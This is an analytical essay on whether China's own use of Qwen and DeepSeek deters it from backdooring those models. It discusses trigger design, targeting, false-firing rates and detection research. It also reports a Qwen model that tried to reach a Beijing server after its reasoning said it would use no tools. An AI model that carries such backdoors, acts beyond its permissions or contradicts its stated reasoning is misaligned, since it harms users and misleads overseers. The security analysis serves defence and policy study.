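# Does a state's own use of its open AI models restrain it from sabotaging them?

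## The argument that home use restrains sabotage

Chinese companies publish many of their best AI models as files that anyone can download. The two best-known families are Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek. Foreign firms build products on these models, and so do Chinese ministries, city governments, state enterprises and private companies. American officials worry that Beijing could get a developer to hide a flaw in the models and then use it against foreigners. One reply is that the same flaw would be in China's own systems, and that a government has good reason not to sabotage a model it depends on. The same reasoning would apply to any state that uses its own country's open models.

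### Open weights and backdoors

A large language model's behaviour comes almost entirely from its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts while training it on a huge body of text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone can run the model on their own machines and adapt it. A fully open-source model also comes with its training data and code. None of the Chinese models at the centre of the American debate is fully open-source, because their developers all withhold the training data, as Nikkei Asia explained in an August 2026 article that KrASIA republished.

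A checkpoint is a specific released file of weights. It can be identified by its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the whole file that changes if even one weight changes. The delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it validates model files this way, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). The check confirms that a file is the one the developer released, but doesn't show what the developer put in it.

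Once somebody has downloaded a checkpoint, the developer can post a newer version but cannot patch or delete that copy. Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, told Nikkei Asia, in the article on KrASIA, that released models are hard to remove from the internet, and that Washington's most straightforward option would therefore be to outlaw their use. A developer who planted a flaw and later regretted it could not remove it from copies held by American banks or Chinese ministries. The developer would also have to decide during training whether to plant the flaw, before knowing who at home would come to rely on the model.

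People also use copies of a model to make derivative models, by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), compressing it, or distilling it (training a new model on its outputs). Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built a coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and that appears only in response to a particular input or condition, called the trigger. What the model then does is called the payload. For example, a coding model might normally write sound code but add an exploitable weakness whenever a certain company's name appears in its instructions.

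The missing training data matters so much because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. A backdoor of this sort would come from particular training examples, and outsiders cannot look for them. Commenting on an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, Willison (2025) wrote in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that, with the training data closed, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model would put backdoors into the code it generates. Lambert had observed that many companies refuse to use Qwen and DeepSeek even on their own servers, where the weights cannot send anything back to their makers.

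### Suspicion without a documented case

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, opened an investigation in spring 2026, charging that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". He added, in a statement reported in Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, that the companies are beholden to Chinese law and could have to hand over user data. A state that can demand that data can presumably also demand a change to a training run.

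The investigation ended in November 2026 with a joint report by Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee. Its fifth finding is that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees' chairmen want Congress and the administration to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. In October, the Department of Homeland Security had already ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products.

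In their foreword the chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to "rip and replace". The comparison illustrates the cost of dependence well, but it is less useful as an argument about sabotage because, as an essay in Lawfare notes, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage. The chairmen also write that each product built on a downloaded model carries the original's training and behaviour with it, which is too strong as a general rule. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, described a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model distilled from it that affirmed the evidence. A hidden behaviour such as a backdoor might survive distillation better or worse than open censorship does, but the example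 suggests that inheritance should be measured case by case.

Uren found the House report "a bit handwavy" on the specific risks. He argued that any AI system can have flaws that are hard to detect, and that companies should plan for them wherever the system comes from. Justin Sherman (2026) made a similar argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. He granted that Chinese models could come with backdoors but objected to sorting models into good and bad by country of origin. He cited Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, which used a Chinese model to analyse a break-in after American models refused the work.

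Viola Zhou of the magazine *Rest of World* reported that nobody has publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) repeated her finding on 5 August. Corso told Nikkei Asia that he also knew of no documented case, though he called a backdoor "theoretically possible".

An incident in October 2026, after Zhou's report, came closest to changing that. The Canadian AI company Cohere, a potential rival of Alibaba, asked the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools, but then tried to send a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. It failed only because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. The behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, according to IBTimes UK's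 *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, and Cohere said it could not tell whether anyone had intended it. Outside researchers thought it was more likely an accident of training than a covert design. They suggested in The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* that if Alibaba's practice environments routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model would learn to do the same.

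That explanation fits the reported facts better than sabotage does. Cohere identified no trigger, and the payload was placeholder text. However, a Chinese model on a user's own infrastructure can try to send data back to Beijing if the user lets it act on a machine with an open network connection. Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University, had told Nikkei Asia that such a model "simply cannot" send data back, a common reassurance that this case weakens.

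The absence of a documented backdoor is strong evidence against one only if outside researchers would probably have found it. Suppose they would have found a planted backdoor with probability *d*, and that they never raise a false alarm. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that one exists by 1 − *d*, so the odds fall by 90% if *d* is 0.9 but by only 10% if *d* is 0.1. Nobody has a good estimate of *d* for a carefully made backdoor. If the House committees are right that ordinary evaluations may miss such backdoors, *d* is low, and the absence of a documented one proves little. But since the committees have no documented case either, their suspicion rests on what a developer could do and on who governs the developer.

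Both governments also have motives for what they say. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, dismissed the warnings as a campaign to create a "chilling effect". It cited an Axios report that some in the US government were pushing to highlight potential backdoors as an alternative to a ban. The report is evidence about American motives, but it has no bearing on whether the weights contain backdoors.

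### The restraint argument in five premises

With inspection unable to settle the matter, incentives become more important. The argument from home use runs as follows:

1. The Chinese state relies on these models for work that matters to it. The amount and importance of that work is its home exposure.
2. Home users and foreign users run the same weights, either the same checkpoint or derivatives that keep the flaw.
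3. A flaw planted in those weights could hurt home users. Harm of this kind is blowback.
4. The people who would order the sabotage know about the home exposure and care about it.
5. The harm they expect at home outweighs the gain they expect abroad.

If all five hold, the planners leave the models alone. A simple inequality shows how the premises fit together. Let *G* be the gain that the planners expect abroad, *L* the damage at home if the flaw does harm there, *p* the probability that it does, and *w* the weight, between 0 and 1, that the planners give to such damage. The argument predicts restraint when

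*w* × *p* × *L* > *G*.

Premise 1 is about the size of *L*, premises 2 and 3 are about *p*, premise 4 is about *w*, and premise 5 is the inequality itself. Because the terms on the left are multiplied, the argument can fail if any one of them is near zero, even if the others are large. For example, a state could run Qwen in every ministry and still have little to fear from a flaw with a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm there.

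Open weights give premise 2 only limited support. The company behind a closed service can quietly give different customers different models. Publishing a checkpoint prevents this among foreign users, who can compare hashes to confirm that they all have the same file. But it does not limit what Chinese ministries run, and a state could in principle keep a clean copy for itself.

The main objection is that the planner can aim the trigger abroad. Citing research by the American AI company Anthropic, Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* raised the possibility in early 2025 that a model could write secure code most of the time but insert subtle vulnerabilities "when used by specific ...". A target-keyed trigger is one that occurs in the intended victim's use of the model but not in the planter's own. The objection is to premise 3. On this view, the flaw would not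 do harm at home, even if the state relies on the models and everyone runs identical weights. Targeting therefore lowers *p* in the inequality. If careful aiming cut *p* from 0.5 to 0.005, the damage at home would have to be a hundred times larger to restrain the planners to the same degree.

Corso told Nikkei Asia that current models struggle to retain conditional triggers reliably. An unreliable trigger could miss its target or activate in a session it was not meant for, perhaps in a Chinese office. His doubts carry some weight, but he expressed them in a news interview, and settling the objection requires measurements of how precisely developers can make triggers work.

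A planner could also choose a payload that harms foreign users more than domestic ones, without limiting the trigger to foreign users. If a model sent files to a server under Beijing's control, the result would be disastrous for a foreign bank but a much smaller problem for a Chinese ministry, even if it happened equally often in both. Weak code is different because anyone who finds the weakness can exploit it, including a foreign intelligence service targeting Chinese systems. The restraint argument is therefore strongest for flaws that others could exploit.

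### Entanglement and the fear of retaliation

In deterrence theory, the general mechanism is called entanglement. Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, described it in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (*International Security*, winter 2016/17) as one of four ways to dissuade an attacker. The other three are threats of punishment, defences good enough to deny the attacker any gain, and norms that can make an attack damage the attacker's reputation. Nye used "entanglement" to mean interdependence that makes a successful attack seriously harm the attacker as well as the victim. It can restrain a state even when its target cannot defend itself or hit back, and it depends little on anyone working out who was responsible.

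Nye's best example is from finance. In 2009 the People's Liberation Army urged the Chinese government to sell part of its huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out that the sale would be very costly for China, and the government sided with the bank.

In that example, and in Nye's other one of a Chinese cyberattack on the American power grid, the harm reaches China through the economic ties between the two countries. Shared weights are a more direct link, since any Chinese system that loads the file also has the flaw. But China may find this harm easier to avoid, because a well-aimed trigger could spare Chinese users of the model, though it could not protect Chinese exporters from a collapse in American demand. Nye also acknowledged that precise attacks on minor economic targets might produce little direct blowback.

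The restraint argument concerns only the danger that a planted flaw poses at home, such as a false firing in a Chinese ministry. This danger is easy to confuse with the fear of retaliation. It would remain even if foreigners could never discover the flaw or trace it to Beijing, which would remove the fear of sanctions and bans. If no Chinese body used the model, Beijing would still have sanctions to fear but would face no danger at home.

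China has another reason for caution that depends on how foreigners would react. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and a discovered backdoor could quickly destroy that influence. If Chinese developers have planted no backdoors, the hope of keeping foreign customers might explain why, even if home use played no part.

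Some theorists treat entanglement as a mistake. Nye quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who used the term "self-deterrence" for cases where imagined dangers hold a state back, as when the British expected a new war with Germany to begin with the destruction of London. Nye answered that the expected harm may be real. Either way, the decision to plant a flaw depends on what the planners believe. They will hold back unnecessarily if they overrate the risk of the flaw triggering by mistake, but if they trust the trigger too much, they will go ahead and may damage their own systems.

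Officials in the same state also don't all see the same costs. Nye suggested that some cyber units of the People's Liberation Army may weigh an attack differently from China's economic units. In 2009 the central bank could object because it knew what the army wanted. The ministries that run a model might never be told about a covert change to its training, so they would have no chance to object.

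Entanglement also restrains a state less when the state has less to lose. Nye thought that North Korea, which has few ties to the world economy, might have nothing significant to lose. Similarly, China would have little to lose from a flaw in its open models if it used them only for trials and minor office work, however much it stood to lose through trade.

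## How widely the Chinese state runs Qwen and DeepSeek

How much China could lose at home depends on how many organisations run the models and what they use them for. Nominal exposure is the number of Chinese organisations that run a model. Consequential exposure is the amount of their work in which a hidden flaw could do serious harm before anyone caught it. A city hotline might answer a million questions a year, but if the model gets one wrong, a resident fills in the wrong form and a clerk corrects it. A single model that writes software for an electricity grid could do far more damage, though it adds almost nothing to nominal exposure. The restraint argument depends on consequential exposure, but most published evidence is about nominal exposure.

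### The rush of early 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, on 20 January 2025. By 10 February, Shenzhen's data bureau had installed the full version on the city's government cloud, and on 16 February the city opened R1 services to all its agencies. The city first tested the system's functions, security and behaviour at peak load, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025). Such tests can show that a system stays up and resists ordinary attacks, but they would probably not reveal a backdoor, and the city had less than four weeks after R1's release to look for one.

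China Daily's *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (2025) described other local governments as "racing to embrace cutting-edge technologies". The Chinese think tank Zhiding counted 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) reported that count and gave examples of how cities used the model. Beijing launched an "AI civil servant" that helped businesses register and file forms. Guiyang began with a chatbot, a hotline for non-emergency calls and an emergency dispatch system that could recommend first aid. Only the dispatch system could plausibly put lives at risk. The central government had not announced any adoption. In April, Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025) described similar urban-management tools in Shenzhen's Longhua district and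 in several other cities.

State enterprises also adopted DeepSeek's models in February. *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models* (Li, 2025) lists six energy and chemical groups that had completed private deployments: Sinopec, PetroChina, CNOOC, Sinochem, CHN Energy and China Southern Power Grid. The three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, had already put the models on their cloud services. *DeepSeek R1 来了，点亮数据中心行业新机遇* (S&P Global China Ratings, 2025) lists Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba among the other companies hosting R1. These hosts spread the model further by offering it to customers who never download it.

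State bodies adopted DeepSeek quickly because the best language models before R1 were either foreign-controlled or closed, which made them risky or expensive to use, as Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025) explained. State enterprises were already keen buyers of AI. Sinolytics' *Chinese AI* (2025) counted 931 of their AI procurement projects in 2024, about ten times its earlier figure of 92.

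But many of these enterprises were poorly equipped to use what they bought. Trivium China cited a 2022 survey in which only 4.5% of state-enterprise executives said their digital transformation was meeting expectations, and 60% said their companies were still in the early stages of it. Such a company can install a chatbot in a week, but rebuilding its operations around a language model would probably take more than a year.

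Some of the announcements also overstated the model's role. Three weeks after R1's release, the port of Ningbo-Zhoushan reported that it was using DeepSeek at its automated gates to recognise cargo, vehicles and customs seals. R1 handles only text, so some other system must have been reading the camera images.

If home use restrains sabotage at all, it has done so only since early 2025. When DeepSeek was training R1 in 2024, hardly any Chinese government work ran on its models, so sabotaging R1 would have put little of that work at risk. Someone planning to sabotage a new DeepSeek model in 2026 would know that dozens of governments had installed the last one.

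### What a private deployment runs

In a private deployment, an organisation or its contractor downloads the weights and copies them to servers the organisation controls. In China these servers often contain Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Software on the servers loads the weights and answers requests from staff over the internal network. R1's MIT licence and the Apache 2.0 licence of Alibaba's Qwen3 both allow anyone to use, change and redistribute the weights (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Some buyers instead get devices with DeepSeek already stored on them, and MNI reported in February 2025 that state enterprises were becoming large customers for these.

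The organisation usually wants the model to know about its own business, and commonly does this through retrieval or fine-tuning. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages in the organisation's documents and adds them to the model's input. This leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor remains. Fine-tuning trains the model further on internal data, and a backdoor might or might not survive it. Engineers may also have to convert or compress the weights to run them on a different chip. The resulting file has a different hash from the public checkpoint, even if the model behaves almost identically.

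Public announcements rarely make clear which version is running. Shenzhen's "full version" of R1 was presumably the public checkpoint or a close conversion of it. The energy groups' versions are harder to identify. Li wrote that the groups had deployed DeepSeek "into their proprietary large language models", which could mean a heavily fine-tuned derivative or just a menu that lets staff choose DeepSeek alongside the company's own model.

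Some models named "DeepSeek" are built on other companies' models. The general hospital of the Central Theatre Command of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) runs a model called R1-70B on local servers to suggest treatments, according to Notebookcheck. DeepSeek made the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 by training Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on R1's outputs. It made most of the other small versions from Qwen in the same way. A backdoor in R1 itself would reach the hospital only if it had passed into the smaller model through those outputs. An office that runs a small "DeepSeek" model may be exposed to flaws in Qwen.

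Many companies use models through a hosted service and don't hold the weights. China Securities Journal (2025) reported that the sales company of the carmaker FAW Toyota reached DeepSeek through Tencent's cloud for customer service, while the online publisher Yuewen had deployed R1 independently for its writing assistant. With a hosted service, the cloud company chooses the checkpoint and can replace it for every customer at once. In a 2025 Frost & Sullivan survey of 700 Chinese companies, reported by the Chinese news site Huanqiu, seven in ten used models on a public cloud, either by calling a hosted service or by deploying a model on rented machines. Once told of a flawed model, a few cloud companies could therefore remove it from much of Chinese industry fairly quickly, but they could not remove it from a server in a PLA hospital.

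### The October 2025 guidelines

The Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, published national guidance for government offices on 10 October 2025. Their *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) describe thirteen uses in public services, social governance, office work and decision support, ranging from drafting documents to disaster warnings and help with law enforcement.

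The agencies did not recommend any particular model. For general uses such as answering questions and drafting, they told departments to adopt only market-tested products that the developers have filed with the cyberspace regulators. For specialised work, such as predicting market risks or assisting law enforcement, departments may train models on their own data and expert knowledge. Departments are therefore more likely to run a modified version instead of the public checkpoint when the task is more sensitive. This weakens premise 2 of the restraint argument in the cases where premise 1 is strongest.

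The agencies also want governments to share systems. A province can run the models centrally and provide them to the governments below it. Prefecture-level cities follow the province's requirements, and counties should in principle use the models and computing resources of the level above instead of setting up their own. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments and roughly 2,800 county-level ones, so if all of them complied, the counties would depend on a small number of platforms.

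Such sharing has mixed effects for a planner who fears blowback, because one bad model could reach every county in a province, but the provincial team could also replace it in one place. Sharing also makes deployment counts less reliable as a measure of use. When a county drops its own installation of DeepSeek and connects to the province's, the count falls, even though the county may use the model more than before.

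On security, the agencies asked departments to test models for vulnerabilities before launch, keep logs, monitor the systems in use and block attacks such as prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. Most of the other measures concern wrong answers, forbidden content and leaks. The guidelines don't specifically address a flaw planted by the model's own developer. The agencies did suggest checking outputs across several models, which might incidentally catch such a flaw if the models came from different developers, because they would probably not share the same backdoor.

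The agencies limited how much harm a model could do by giving it a "supportive" role and suggesting that people review its output to the public. They barred departments from entering state secrets into unclassified models, and allowed models into classified systems only "steadily", as the secrecy authorities permit. If departments follow these rules, the most sensitive government work is the least exposed to the models. But the agencies also encouraged departments to explore AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves instead of only advising people.

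Officials have kept pushing for AI adoption in 2026. In February, the head of the commission that supervises central state enterprises told them to provide computing infrastructure and promote AI across the economy, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026). That same month, MLex's *China accelerates AI overhaul for bidding and tendering, boosts infrastructure investment* (2026) reported that the planning agency and seven other departments wanted faster adoption in public tendering, where a manipulated model could misdirect large sums. These instructions show only what officials want to happen. Slides from the Fujian provincial government include Qwen and DeepSeek models in an overview of the field, but they also include GPT-5, so a model's appearance there does not show that Fujian's offices use it.

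### Qwen leads in business and DeepSeek in the army

The figures that best distinguish Qwen's use from DeepSeek's come from private industry. For its report *中国GenAI市场洞察* (2025), the consultancy Frost & Sullivan questioned heads of IT, technical directors and AI project managers in finance, manufacturing, the internet industry and other sectors. It estimated that Chinese enterprises used more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day in the first half of 2025. Qwen's share was 17.7%, ahead of 14.1% for ByteDance's Doubao and 10.3% for DeepSeek.

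Qwen's share rose to 32.1% in the second half of the year, according to ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026), which summarises a report in the business magazine Caijing. The website Aigazine, a weaker source, gives the same figure for Qwen and 18.4% for DeepSeek. If both figures are right, the two model families' combined share of enterprise use rose from 28% to just over 50% in six months.

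These shares don't directly measure exposure to the open weights. Alibaba offers some of its strongest Qwen models, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service, so part of Qwen's share comes from models that foreigners can't download. It's also impossible to count every copy on a private server. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote that no central source has the full picture, and The Wire China made the same point about Chinese adoption in February 2026. Token share doesn't measure importance either, since a customer-service bot can use more tokens than a model that writes a few hundred lines of code for a bank.

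China requires developers to register every AI model they offer to the public. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these records up to November 2025. Private companies dominated the records. State-affiliated institutions mostly deployed assistants for narrow jobs, including seven customer-service assistants at state-controlled banks and five medical assistants at public hospitals. Qian concluded that state actors were "still scratching the surface". But the registry leaves out internal and military systems, so it would not show, for example, a bank using a model to write its software.

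The registry also lists model families, not versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single entry. This matters because premise 2 requires home and foreign users to run the same weights at the same time. If a ministry still uses R1 while American companies download DeepSeek's newest model, a flaw in the new model would not affect the ministry until it upgraded, and the planners of the sabotage could use that time. The Cyberspace Administration and the planning agency told departments to keep updating their base models, which should shorten the delay, but there is no public measure of how long the delay lasts.

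The Chinese military uses DeepSeek much more than Qwen. Reuters reviewed procurement records from 2025 and found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of documents over six months that explicitly asked for DeepSeek-based tools. The procurement site carries around 25,000 notices a day, or several million in six months, so requests for DeepSeek were a tiny fraction of the total, though the site would not list secret purchases.

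Reported military uses are poorly verified. The state arms maker Norinco presented a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could drive itself on combat-support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Reuters could not confirm the university's claim or establish whether all the products it reviewed existed. The security company Recorded Future judged it very likely, in *Artificial Eyes*, that Chinese military intelligence tools use models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud division, Meta and OpenAI. The PLA's exposure is therefore spread over several developers.

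Cheung and Lau cite Chinese military writers who feared that the models' openness could allow "adversarial manipulation" and wanted extra verification before wide deployment. These writers were worried about enemies tampering with the models, but an officer who shares that worry would also have reason to object to a flaw his own side had planted, if he knew about it.

Police use of the models is mostly still at the pilot stage. Cheung and Lau found plans to connect DeepSeek to video surveillance and case databases, but officers use it mainly for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

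### Where a hidden flaw would matter

Code is probably the state's most serious exposure, because a weakness in a program remains after its owner replaces the model that wrote it. Sinopec planned to use DeepSeek's programming ability in seismic data processing and reservoir development. Frost & Sullivan found that open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek had begun to replace closed ones for code generation in Chinese companies. Neither source gives the amount of code the models write for state bodies, or the share that staff review before it runs. Still, some state enterprises have strong technical departments, and their programmers have probably used free models that are good at programming.

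Agents are a newer and faster-growing exposure. When Qian examined the registry, only three of the state-affiliated entries resembled agents, and one of those belonged to a carmaker in which the state held about 8%. A few months later, in March 2026, crowds in Beijing and Shenzhen queued for help installing OpenClaw, an agent that uses other software to complete tasks (AP, 2026). Tencent built it into WeChat, the messaging app that much of China also uses for payments. An agent can send a file or run a command before anyone has read its output, so a backdoor in one could work without a person acting on its advice. But OpenClaw can run on many models, so its popularity doesn't show how many agents use Qwen or DeepSeek.

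Industrial control would be the most serious use, but there is the least evidence for it. PV Tech lists production optimisation and equipment management among DeepSeek's uses in the energy industry. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China's leaders have encouraged local governments to speed up AI deployment across critical infrastructure. Suggesting a maintenance schedule to an engineer is very different from opening valves or switching power lines, and none of these accounts describes DeepSeek or Qwen doing the latter. Sinopec and Sinochem reportedly plan to use the models for research, data processing, customer service and handling complex information.

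The Chinese state runs these models widely, so Premise 1 holds for nominal exposure, but it holds more weakly for exposure that should worry a planner. In most documented uses, a flaw would cause embarrassment or extra work, and the dangerous uses are either still only planned or out of public view. The balance is shifting towards dangerous uses as companies give models more code to write and more tasks to carry out alone. The table's last column gives a judgement of what would happen if a flaw were triggered during ordinary work in each sector.

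| Sector | Evidence | Model | Task | Consequence of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and provinces | Thome: 72 governments by early March 2025, on Zhiding's count | DeepSeek, mainly R1 | Hotlines, forms, drafting; emergency dispatch in Guiyang | Mostly minor, but possibly deadly in dispatch |
| Central energy and chemical enterprises | Li: private deployments at six groups | DeepSeek inside company systems | Data analysis and customer service; programming planned at Sinopec | Serious if flawed code reaches operating systems |
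| Telecom operators | S&P Global China Ratings: all three host R1 | DeepSeek R1 | Providing the model to cloud customers | Wide reach, but the operator can replace the model centrally |
| State banks and public hospitals | Qian: seven bank and five medical assistants | Not specified | Customer questions, medical assistance | Minor for bank enquiries, potentially serious for patients |
| Police | Cheung and Lau: mostly pilots | DeepSeek | Drafting; trials with case data and video | Minor at present, larger if officers come to rely on it |
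| Military | Reuters: a dozen tenders for DeepSeek, one for Qwen | Mainly DeepSeek | Planning tools, drones and vehicles, often unverified | Potentially severe, but the extent of real use is secret |
| Private industry | ETO and Aigazine: 32.1% of enterprise use for Qwen and 18.4% for DeepSeek in late 2025 | Qwen ahead of DeepSeek | Code, data analysis, customer service, some agents | Serious for code and agents, with companies bearing the first losses |

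## How a hidden flaw could harm the state that planted it

Wide use of Qwen and DeepSeek in China restrains sabotage only if a planted flaw could hurt Chinese users. It could do so in four ways. The backdoor could activate by accident while someone in China is using the model. A rival could find the trigger and use it on Chinese systems. Insecure code that the model wrote abroad could reach China in shared software, or the flaw itself could reach China in a derivative model. The training that planted the flaw could also make the model behave worse even when the trigger is absent. A state that prevents one of these harms may still be exposed to the others.

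### False firing in a Chinese session

The backdoor fires falsely only when a Chinese user's input happens to contain the trigger, or something close enough that the model reacts the same way. If Chinese users send *N* requests a day and the backdoor fires falsely on a fraction *q* of them, the expected number of false firings is *N* × *q* a day.

Chinese users could plausibly send a billion requests a day, though the true number isn't public. Frost & Sullivan's estimates for early 2025 imply that Chinese enterprises put about 2.8 trillion tokens a day through Qwen and DeepSeek, which would be 2,800 tokens per request. At that volume, if *q* is one in a million, the backdoor fires in China 1,000 times a day. To expect fewer than one false firing a year, the planter needs *q* to be below one in 365 billion, or about 3 in a trillion.

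By this standard, everyday words are far too common to use as triggers. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested backdoors that inserted malicious code in response to the words "please", "function" and "given", which appeared in 0.1%, 15% and 23% of ordinary coding instructions respectively. Even "please" would trigger the backdoor by accident a million times a day if it were as common in Chinese requests.

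A state planting a backdoor would therefore choose a rarer trigger, but the model may also respond to inputs that only resemble it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor, and that in some models a single token from the trigger is enough. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words that had not been used to plant the backdoors also produced harmful responses.

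The fuzziness has limits. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a French research model whose makers had planted a harmless trigger. Three Latin words switch its output from English to French. The exact phrase worked 98.9% of the time, and four of the five other word orders worked at least 96%. Reversing the phrase cut the rate to 70%, and scrambling the fragments of the words cut it to 12%. Three rare Latin words are almost as unlikely to appear in a Chinese tax office in the wrong order as in the right one, so a trigger that tolerates changes in word order adds little to *q*.

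A trigger's fuzziness matters more when the trigger is a topic. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a model to drop its safeguards when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden, but it also dropped them for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. A trigger that covers a category of people or organisations could easily include some that Chinese users ask about.

Researchers have measured false firing, but on far too few inputs to settle the matter. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested 5,000 ordinary queries. One-word triggers fired falsely on about 1% of them, and triggers of four or five words on about 0.1%. At a billion requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean a million false firings daily. The results in *BadMoE* (2025) look better for a state planting a backdoor. On 2,464 inputs without the trigger, the backdoored models had no false activations,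 except for one DeepSeek model on one set of news texts.

A test with no false firings can only put an upper limit on their rate. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)^*n*, or roughly *e*^(−*nq*), which falls to 5% when *nq* is about 3. So to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *q*, a tester needs about 3/*q* trials without a false firing. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean run of 2,464 inputs therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.12%, which would still allow 1.2 million false firings a day. To confirm that the rate is below 3 in a trillion, the planter would need about a trillion clean trials, or three years of the whole country's requests.

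A state planting a backdoor could not run such a test before releasing the model. It could instead choose a long random string as the trigger and calculate how rarely that string would occur by chance, but the calculation covers only exact matches. Testing many similar strings would also help, provided the state thought of the right ones. The state's own use of the model also changes after release. If a ministry adds a heading to a standard form and the heading happens to resemble the trigger, every copy of the form could set off the backdoor.

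Most false firings might still do little harm, depending on the payload. Weak code does no harm until it goes into use and somebody exploits the weakness. Suppose the backdoor fires falsely 1,000 times a day, or 365,000 times a year. If one in a thousand flawed pieces of code reaches a working system, and attackers exploit one in a thousand of those, China would suffer about one break-in every three years. An agent that deletes or leaks files does its damage immediately. If one in a hundred of the same false firings happened in agents with permission to do this, there would be 3,650 incidents a year.

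A state worried about harming itself would therefore prefer a flaw that makes the model write weak code to one that makes it take destructive actions. As Chinese offices give AI agents more permissions, a flaw that causes destructive actions becomes more dangerous to China itself, even if *q* stays the same.

### A rival finds the trigger

A foreign intelligence service can download the same weights that a Chinese ministry uses and search them for a hidden trigger. If it finds one, it can publish the discovery or secretly use the trigger. Publication would embarrass Beijing, but Chinese users could then replace the model. Secret use would be more dangerous for them because they wouldn't know to replace it. A criminal group that found the trigger would have the same choice.

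To use the trigger, the attacker must get it into the input of a Chinese model. That is easy with a city hotline that accepts text from anyone. An energy company's internal model is harder to reach, but it may read documents from outside, such as a supplier's bid. The payload must also be useful to the attacker. Insecure code or a destructive command would be useful, but a transfer of files to Beijing would not.

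The hardest step is probably finding the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, so Microsoft built a scanner that prompts a model to repeat fragments of this data, which often include the trigger, and then ranks the likely candidates. It worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, whereas insecure code varies from one request to the next. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code, and it may miss triggers that depend on context.

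Some models have backdoors, but the text they generate contains very little sign of them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues tested a simpler search on a collection of about 800 backdoored models. They tried each candidate trigger on many prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 test cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put it among about 24,000 random tokens, so the search was certain to try it. Three methods that had to construct a trigger from scratch never found the planted one. The search also requires the rival to know which behaviour to look for.

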